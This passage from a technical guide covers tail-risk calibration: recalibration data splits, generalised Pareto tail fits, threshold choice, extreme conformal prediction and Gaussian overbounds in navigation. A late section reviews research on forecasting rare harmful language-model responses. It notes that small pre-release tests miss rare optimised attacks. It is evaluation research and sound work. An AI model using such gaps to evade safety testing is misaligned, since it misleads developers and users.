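Recalibration needs separate sets of cases for training the model, fitting the correction and testing the result. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend this split, but in their own experiments they fitted the correction to the training data and saw no serious overfitting. Doing so is risky with a flexible model, because its training residuals are usually smaller than its errors on new cases. A correction fitted to those residuals would make the forecasts too narrow.

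Setting data aside for the correction can increase error when there is little data. On their smallest dataset, Wessel and Allen set aside about 170 cases, or roughly 35 per interval. The linear regression's error within intervals was 0.064, compared with 0.035 when they used all the training data to fit both the model and the correction. Kuleshov and colleagues suggest cross-validation as an alternative. The developer divides the data into several parts, trains a model on all but one, and fits that model's correction on the omitted part. The developer repeats this for each part and averages the corrected forecasts.

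Related cases should stay together when the data are split into calibration and test sets. If forecasts for one hurricane appear in both, the test will overstate how well the correction works, so splitting by year, as Cucuzzella and colleagues did, is safer than splitting at random. For forecasts made over time, the correction should use only earlier outcomes. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) follows this rule for financial forecasts, refitting the correction as new PIT values arrive. A shorter fitting window lets the correction adapt faster but contains fewer extremes.

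The calibration set must also have the same mix of ordinary and extreme cases as real use. Dumitrescu and colleagues gave extreme cases extra weight in training, which made their model overstate the chance of extremes for all inputs. They corrected the probabilities with a separate calibration set. If they had given extremes the same extra weight in that set, the error would have remained.

After the correction, the analyst should recompute the occurrence ratio and conditional PIT values on the test set, at thresholds chosen in advance, for both tails and within groups defined by the inputs. A flat PIT histogram is weak evidence at this stage, because quantile recalibration produces one almost automatically. The analyst should also compare the CRPS and log score before and after, to see whether the correction made the predictions worse outside the tails. An analyst who tries several corrections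 and keeps the one that does best on the test set needs new data to estimate its performance fairly.

Even with 10,000 independent test cases, the occurrence ratio at the 99.9% quantile would have a standard error of about 0.3, so a correction that looks successful at that level could still be wrong by half.

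## Estimating risks beyond the largest observed error

An analyst who needs a 1-in-10,000 quantile but has only 1,000 residuals has about a 90% chance of having no data beyond it. Counting and recalibration maps can't supply the tail beyond the data, so any estimate has to assume something about how it continues. A Gaussian forecast makes a strong assumption, because two parameters that mostly reflect ordinary outcomes determine its whole tail. Extreme value theory, the study of rare large values, makes a weaker assumption and estimates the tail from the largest observations alone.

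### The generalised Pareto approximation

The method starts with a high threshold u and considers only the excesses, the amounts by which outcomes exceed it. If u is high enough, the chance that an excess is larger than x is approximately

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ is a scale and ξ is a shape parameter. This is the generalised Pareto distribution. McNeil and Frey (1999), in *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series*, note that the approximation holds for essentially all the common continuous distributions. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, compare it to the central limit theorem, since one family of curves describes the limit for very different starting distributions.

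| Shape ξ | Tail above the threshold | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Power law, with probability falling as x^(−1/ξ) | Pareto, Student's t (ξ is 1 divided by the degrees of freedom) |
| 0 | Exponential, exp(−x/σ) | Normal, log-normal, gamma |
| Below 0 | Stops at u − σ/ξ | Uniform, beta |

The variance is infinite if ξ is 0.5 or more, and so is the mean if ξ is 1 or more.

Belzile and Davison (2026) write in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* that the shape parameter ξ for a normal distribution approaches its limit of 0 so slowly that it is negative for all practical purposes. Their formula for ξ at a finite threshold gives about −0.16 at 2 standard deviations and −0.09 at 3. A precise estimate of zero at those thresholds would therefore indicate a tail heavier than a Gaussian's.

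Let s be the share of all outcomes that exceed u. Multiplying s by the formula above gives the chance of passing any higher value, and solving for the value gives the quantile that outcomes exceed with probability p:

u + (σ/ξ) · [(s/p)^ξ − 1], or u + σ · ln(s/p) when ξ = 0.

### From 25 exceedances to a 1-in-10,000 quantile

Suppose 25 of 1,000 z-scores exceed 2, and the best fit to their excesses has ξ = 0.2 and σ = 0.55. For the 99.9% quantile, s/p is 0.025/0.001 = 25, and 25^0.2 is 1.904, so the quantile is 2 + 2.75 × 0.904 = 4.49. For the 99.99% quantile, s/p is 250 and the quantile is 7.55. The corresponding Gaussian quantiles are 3.09 and 3.72. In the electricity example, the 1-in-10,000 level of demand is 1,377 MW under the tail fit, compared with 1,186 MW under the Gaussian.

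These estimates are close to the true quantiles, 4.57 and 7.50, of the scaled Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom. The probability of demand above 1,300 MW is 1 in 3,600 under the fitted tail, compared with 1 in 3,500 under the Student's t and 1 in 290,000 under the earlier recalibrated Gaussian.

Parameters estimated from only 25 exceedances would usually be less accurate than these. In large samples, the standard error of the shape parameter ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of exceedances, which gives 0.24 here. Shapes of 0 and 0.4 are both within one standard error of the estimate. The next table shows how much they change the answer, first with the scale held at 0.55 and then with the scale adjusted to keep the average excess at 0.69.

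| Tail | Scale | 99.9% quantile | 99.99% | 99.999% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| ξ = 0.2 | 0.55 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 12.4 |
| ξ = 0 | 0.55 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| ξ = 0.4 | 0.55 | 5.6 | 13.1 | 32.1 |
| ξ = 0, same average excess | 0.69 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| ξ = 0.4, same average excess | 0.41 | 4.7 | 10.4 | 24.5 |

The last two rows are more realistic, because a fit with a larger ξ normally has a smaller scale. In those rows, the 99.9% quantile is between 4.2 and 4.7, which is precise enough for many decisions. The 99.99% quantile could be anywhere from 5.8 to 10.4, and the 99.999% quantile is hardly known. Even so, the quantiles in every row are well above the Gaussian ones. The number of exceedances matters much less than the shape. With 20 or 30 exceedances instead of 25, the 99.99% quantile would be 7.2 or 7.9.

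A forecaster who needs a single probability can average over the plausible shapes. If the three shapes with the same average excess are equally likely, the chance of an error above 12.4 standard deviations is about 1 in 42,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 for ξ = 0.2 alone, because almost all of the average comes from the heaviest tail. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak, 2025) does this with a Bayesian model of 4,055 records of losses from floods, storms and extreme temperatures in the European Union between 1980 and 2023. If a loss at least as bad as the worst 1% occurs, the model gives a 95% chance that it will be between about €5 billion and €37 billion. Although this range includes uncertainty about the tail, its upper end is only slightly above the largest recorded loss, €35 billion.

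### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold gives more exceedances but includes ordinary outcomes that the approximation doesn't fit, while a high one leaves too few to estimate the shape. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways to choose the threshold. They recommend keeping at least about 20 exceedances and using a smaller fraction of the data as the sample grows, rather than a fixed share such as the top 5%.

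The oldest diagnostics use the fact that a generalised Pareto tail keeps the same ξ when the threshold rises. The average excess over a higher threshold v is then

(σ + ξ(v − u))/(1 − ξ),

which is a straight line in v. In the example it rises from 0.69 above a threshold of 2 to 0.94 above 3. For a normal distribution it falls from 0.37 to 0.28. The analyst plots the average excess against the threshold and picks the lowest threshold beyond which the plot looks straight. With 25 exceedances of 2, though, only about five would be above 3, so the right-hand end of the plot is mostly noise.

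The choice of threshold may matter less for quantiles than for the shape. McNeil and Frey simulated samples of 1,000 from a Student's t with 4 degrees of freedom and estimated the 99% quantile. The error was smallest with about 100 exceedances and changed little above about 50. The Hill estimator, a popular alternative that works only for power-law tails, became less accurate above about 70. Belzile and Davison similarly found that, in a long record of summer rainfall from Padua, the fitted shape varied considerably with the threshold while the estimated 100-year rainfall stayed nearly constant.

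A stable estimate can still have a misleading margin of error. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) warns that relying on a single threshold gives poorly calibrated uncertainty, and develops a way to include threshold uncertainty in the final estimate. A simpler precaution is to report the quantile for several defensible thresholds.

### Modelling the variance first

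Fitting a tail to raw errors mixes low-noise and high-noise cases, which can change ξ. In the earlier example from Allen and colleagues, where outcomes are exponential with gamma-distributed rates, each outcome's own tail has ξ = 0. But if the rates have mean 1 and variance γ, the pooled outcomes follow a generalised Pareto distribution with ξ = γ exactly. A tail fitted to the pooled outcomes would match the long-run frequency of extremes but misstate the risk on any particular day.

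McNeil and Frey therefore model the changing variance first and the tail second. For daily financial losses, they write each day's loss as

Xₜ = μₜ + σₜZₜ,

where μₜ and σₜ depend on earlier days and the Zₜ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit μₜ and a GARCH model of σₜ to the last 1,000 days, using the Gaussian likelihood. This gives reasonable estimates of μₜ and σₜ even if the Zₜ are not normal.
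2. Divide each residual by its fitted σₜ and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the 100 largest results.
3. Multiply the resulting quantile by tomorrow's forecast σ and add tomorrow's forecast μ.

For a full predictive distribution, the forecaster can use the observed standardised residuals for the middle and fit a separate tail at each end. In one 1,000-day stretch of the S&P 500 that included the crash of October 1987, the estimated ξ was 0.22 for losses (standard error 0.12) and −0.10 for gains (standard error 0.09). A Student's t fitted to the same data had to use one shape for both tails, and it understated the losses and overstated the gains.

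McNeil and Frey tested one-day forecasts on the S&P 500, the German DAX index, BMW shares, the dollar–pound exchange rate and the price of gold. The table sums their exceedance counts over the five series, which together cover about 24,400 days. The last column shows how many of 15 binomial tests, one for each series and quantile, were rejections.

| Method | Above the 95% quantile | Above the 99% | Above the 99.5% | Rejections |
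|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1,220 | 244 | 122 | |
| GARCH, generalised Pareto tail | 1,191 | 236 | 135 | 0 |
| GARCH, Student's t | 1,256 | 260 | 136 | 0 |
| GARCH, normal | 1,123 | 363 | 238 | 11 |
| Generalised Pareto tail on raw losses | 1,206 | 260 | 149 | 3 |

As is typical, the normal version produced too few exceedances at 95% and nearly twice the expected number at 99.5%. Fitting the tail to raw losses gave total counts close to those expected, but the exceedances often clustered during crises because the forecast could not respond to rising volatility. The two-step method was closest to the expected count in 11 of the 15 cases, but its lead over the Student's t version was small, and neither was ever rejected.

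The method did less well on the size of losses. McNeil and Frey tested whether it understated the average loss beyond each quantile, and it failed 4 of 15 tests at the 5% level, while the normal version failed all 15. These backtests also provide little evidence about extrapolation, because the forecasts stayed within the range of the data. With 1,000 days in each fitting window, about five residuals should lie beyond the 99.5% quantile.

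### Conformal prediction and its limit

Conformal prediction builds intervals around any model's predictions without assuming a distribution. In the split version, the analyst computes a score, such as the outcome minus the predicted value, for each of n held-out cases. For an upper limit with coverage 1 − α, the analyst sorts the scores from lowest to highest, takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and adds it to each new prediction. If the new case is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 possible ranks. The outcome is therefore at or below the limit with probability at least 1 − α.

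With 1,000 held-out cases, a 99% limit uses the 991st score and a 99.9% limit uses the 1,000th, which is the largest. A 99.99% limit would need the 1,001st score, which doesn't exist, so the method sets the limit to infinity. With n held-out cases, the limit is infinite whenever the level is above n/(n + 1), so a finite 99.99% limit needs at least 9,999 cases.

Near that boundary, the guarantee is also weaker than it may appear, because it holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 1,000 cases, the 99.9% limit depends on the single largest score. The true probability of exceeding that limit is above 0.1% in 37% of calibration sets and above 0.3% in 5%. Like quantile recalibration, the method also gets coverage right only on average over all inputs.

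Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, get finite limits at higher levels by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest scores. The fitted quantile can be too low, so they use the upper end of a confidence interval for it. If the interval contains the true (1 − α₁) quantile of the scores with probability 1 − α₂, its upper end is at or above that quantile with at least the same probability. A new score therefore falls below the upper end with probability at least (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂). For a 99.99% limit, the analyst can set α₁ = α₂ = 0.005% and use the upper end of a 99.995% confidence interval for the 99.995% quantile.

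The argument is sound if the confidence interval has its nominal coverage, which is hard to achieve. The generalised Pareto approximation must hold out to the quantile in question, and the interval must be accurate at a confidence level of 99.995%. Pasche and colleagues acknowledge that the method lacks the finite-sample guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction, and add that no method can provide one beyond the data without further assumptions about the distribution.

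They tested the method on simulated outcomes with Student's t noise, whose degrees of freedom varied with the inputs between about 3 and 10. They used 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and levels from 99.9% to 99.999%, and fitted the tail to the top 5% of scores. The fitted quantile alone often gave too little coverage with small calibration sets. The upper end of a profile-likelihood interval, which can extend further above the estimate than below it, gave enough coverage on average in every setting when the underlying predictions were ideal. When the predictions came from a neural network, coverage fell slightly short in only one setting, at the 99.999% level. With normal noise, the limits were wider than necessary.

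In the hardest setting, with 1,000 calibration cases and a 99.999% level, the profile-likelihood calculation ran into numerical difficulty in 85% of repetitions. Pasche and colleagues recommend trying a slightly different threshold or falling back on a bootstrap interval. Both are reasonable, but when the calculation fails this often on 50 exceedances, the data are probably too limited to support an estimate at that level.

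Pasche and colleagues mainly apply their method to the river Aare in Bern, which has flooded the city several times. Several models forecast the next day's average flow from rainfall and upstream flow over the previous ten days. Pasche and colleagues calibrated the limits on ten years of data, giving more weight to days from the same season, and tested them on the following 38 years. The models' own quantiles usually gave too little coverage. Ordinary conformal limits made coverage worse at moderately extreme levels and were infinite at the two highest levels. The extreme version met its coverage target at every level above 95%, for every model.

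At the 99.99% level, a correct limit would be exceeded 1.4 times on average in those 38 years. A limit with twice the stated exceedance rate would still have a 23% chance of being exceeded at most once, so the test can't reliably distinguish the two. Pasche and colleagues also left out the data after 1999 because the river's behaviour had changed substantially. Someone calibrating the limits in the 1990s would not have known this change was coming.

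### Widening the Gaussian to be safe

Satellite navigation uses a more conservative approach. Safety-critical users need a protection level, a bound that the position error should exceed only with a very small stated probability. The systems that supply error information have little bandwidth, so they describe each error with a few numbers, often just the standard deviation of a Gaussian. They choose the standard deviation so that the Gaussian is an overbound, meaning it gives at least as much probability as the true distribution to errors beyond any given distance in either direction. *Jackknife ARAIM* and other work on navigation (2025) use the smallest standard deviation that meets this condition.

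The main benefit is that overbounds on individual errors can be combined into an overbound on their sum. A position error is a weighted sum of the errors in the distances to several satellites. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors*, credit DeCleene (2000) with proving that if the distributions of the errors and their bounds are all symmetric with a single peak, the sum of the bounds also bounds the sum of the errors.

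With heavy tails, this safety requires a much wider Gaussian. The next table shows the standard deviation a Gaussian needs to bound the scaled Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom down to a given probability, and the resulting 99.9% quantile in the electricity example. The true 99.9% quantile is 1,228 MW.

| Bound holds down to a chance of | Standard deviation needed | Stated 99.9% quantile |
|---|---|---|
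| 1 in 1,000 | 1.48 | 1,228 MW |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.02 | 1,311 MW |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.82 | 1,436 MW |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.86 | 1,906 MW |

An operator who wants protection against errors as rare as 1 in 10,000 has to double the standard deviation, which widens the 50% interval until it contains 86% of outcomes. The operator should therefore keep a separate forecast for daily planning.

Li and colleagues get a tighter bound by using a Cauchy curve, which has a sharp peak, for the centre of the distribution and a Gaussian for the tails. For symmetric heavy-tailed errors, this cut the average vertical protection level by 15% compared with a single Gaussian. For lopsided errors in real data, the reduction was 21% compared with one existing method and 47% compared with another.

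No Gaussian overbound exists if the true tail decays exponentially or as a power law, because such a tail eventually exceeds any Gaussian's. The analyst can then bound the errors only down to a stated probability, and the proof about sums no longer applies because it requires the bound to hold at every distance. A single Gaussian centred on zero also fails if the median error is not zero, because it puts exactly half its probability on each side of zero. Navigation engineers use a pair of Gaussians shifted in opposite directions in this case, which widens the bound further.

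An overbound also relies on extrapolation. Engineers fit it to a sample of errors, and a wide enough Gaussian can bound the tails of any finite sample because the sample has a largest error. The true tail determines whether that Gaussian also bounds larger errors.

### Forecasting rare language-model behaviours

AI developers have a similar problem when they test a chatbot on a few thousand requests before releasing it to users who will send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) compares a Gaussian with a tail-based method for extrapolating from small tests to large deployments, using enough data to check the extrapolations.

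For each request, the method estimates the probability p that the model will respond in a specified harmful way, which can be above zero even if the model usually refuses. It converts p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. It then takes the ten highest scores in the test set, plots the logarithm of the share of requests above each score, fits a straight line to the points and extends it to higher scores. A straight line on this plot corresponds to an exponential tail, so the method is a generalised Pareto extrapolation with ξ fixed at 0. The alternative was to fit a normal distribution to all the scores.

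Jones and colleagues studied requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of harm among 10,000 to 90,000. The tail method was wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, and the normal distribution by 2.4. The tail method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. The gap was much larger for forecasts of how often a request would exceed a high probability of harm, where the tail method was typically wrong by a factor of 6 or 7 and the normal distribution by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000.

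That is good evidence against extrapolating from the middle of the distribution, but weaker evidence for the tail method, since the test and deployment requests came from the same generator. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the model's response began with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models.

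Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error into three parts. The first comes from noise in the highest test scores, which usually pushes the forecast too high when the line is fitted to ten points. The second comes from curvature, which makes the forecast too low if the tail is heavier than exponential and too high if it is lighter. The third arises when deployment includes a rare kind of request that the test set lacks. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test set of 44 prompts would contain none of them 87% of the time, while a deployment set of 891 would contain at least one 94% of the time. A curve fitted to the other prompts could not show how the model responds to those attacks.

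Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures lie closer to the line. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 with very little change to the model. The remedy applies only where the developer controls the source of the errors, so it can't help an electricity forecaster with errors caused by the weather. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory to forecast the worst request, but its deployment set is only a little over twice the size of its evaluation set, which makes the extrapolation much easier.

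### How much of this is guesswork

These methods describe a part of the tail that nobody has observed. Engelke and colleagues agree that there is no information in regions without data and that any guarantee there needs additional assumptions. But people who design flood walls or set power reserves still need an estimate of the risk, and keeping the Gaussian is also an assumption, which the largest residuals often contradict.

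The analyst can test some of the extrapolation by comparing the observed excesses with the fitted generalised Pareto distribution, checking that the quantile is stable over a range of thresholds, and running exceedance tests on new data up to the highest level with enough cases. The analyst can also try out the extrapolation on a larger archive from a similar problem. For example, 100,000 old residuals can be split into 100 samples of 1,000. The analyst estimates the 99.99% quantile from each sample and counts how many of the 100,000 residuals exceed it. The correct number is about ten. This shows the typical size and direction of the error, and it tests the whole procedure, including the choice of threshold.

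These checks cannot rule out a cause of error that has not yet appeared in the data. Suppose an equipment fault adds 20 standard deviations to the error on one day in 20,000. About 95% of 1,000-day samples would contain no such fault, and in those samples the fitted tail in the worked example would look just as good. But the fault would make errors above 12.4 standard deviations about six times as frequent as the fit implies. Only engineering knowledge of how the equipment can fail protects against this. Such knowledge can also set an upper limit on demand that the fitted curve would otherwise exceed.

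The checks also assume that the future resembles the past, and this assumption failed for the Aare after 1999. The analyst can look for such a change by comparing recent and older exceedances at moderate levels, where they are common enough to count. A change that affects only the far tail would go unnoticed until it had caused damage.
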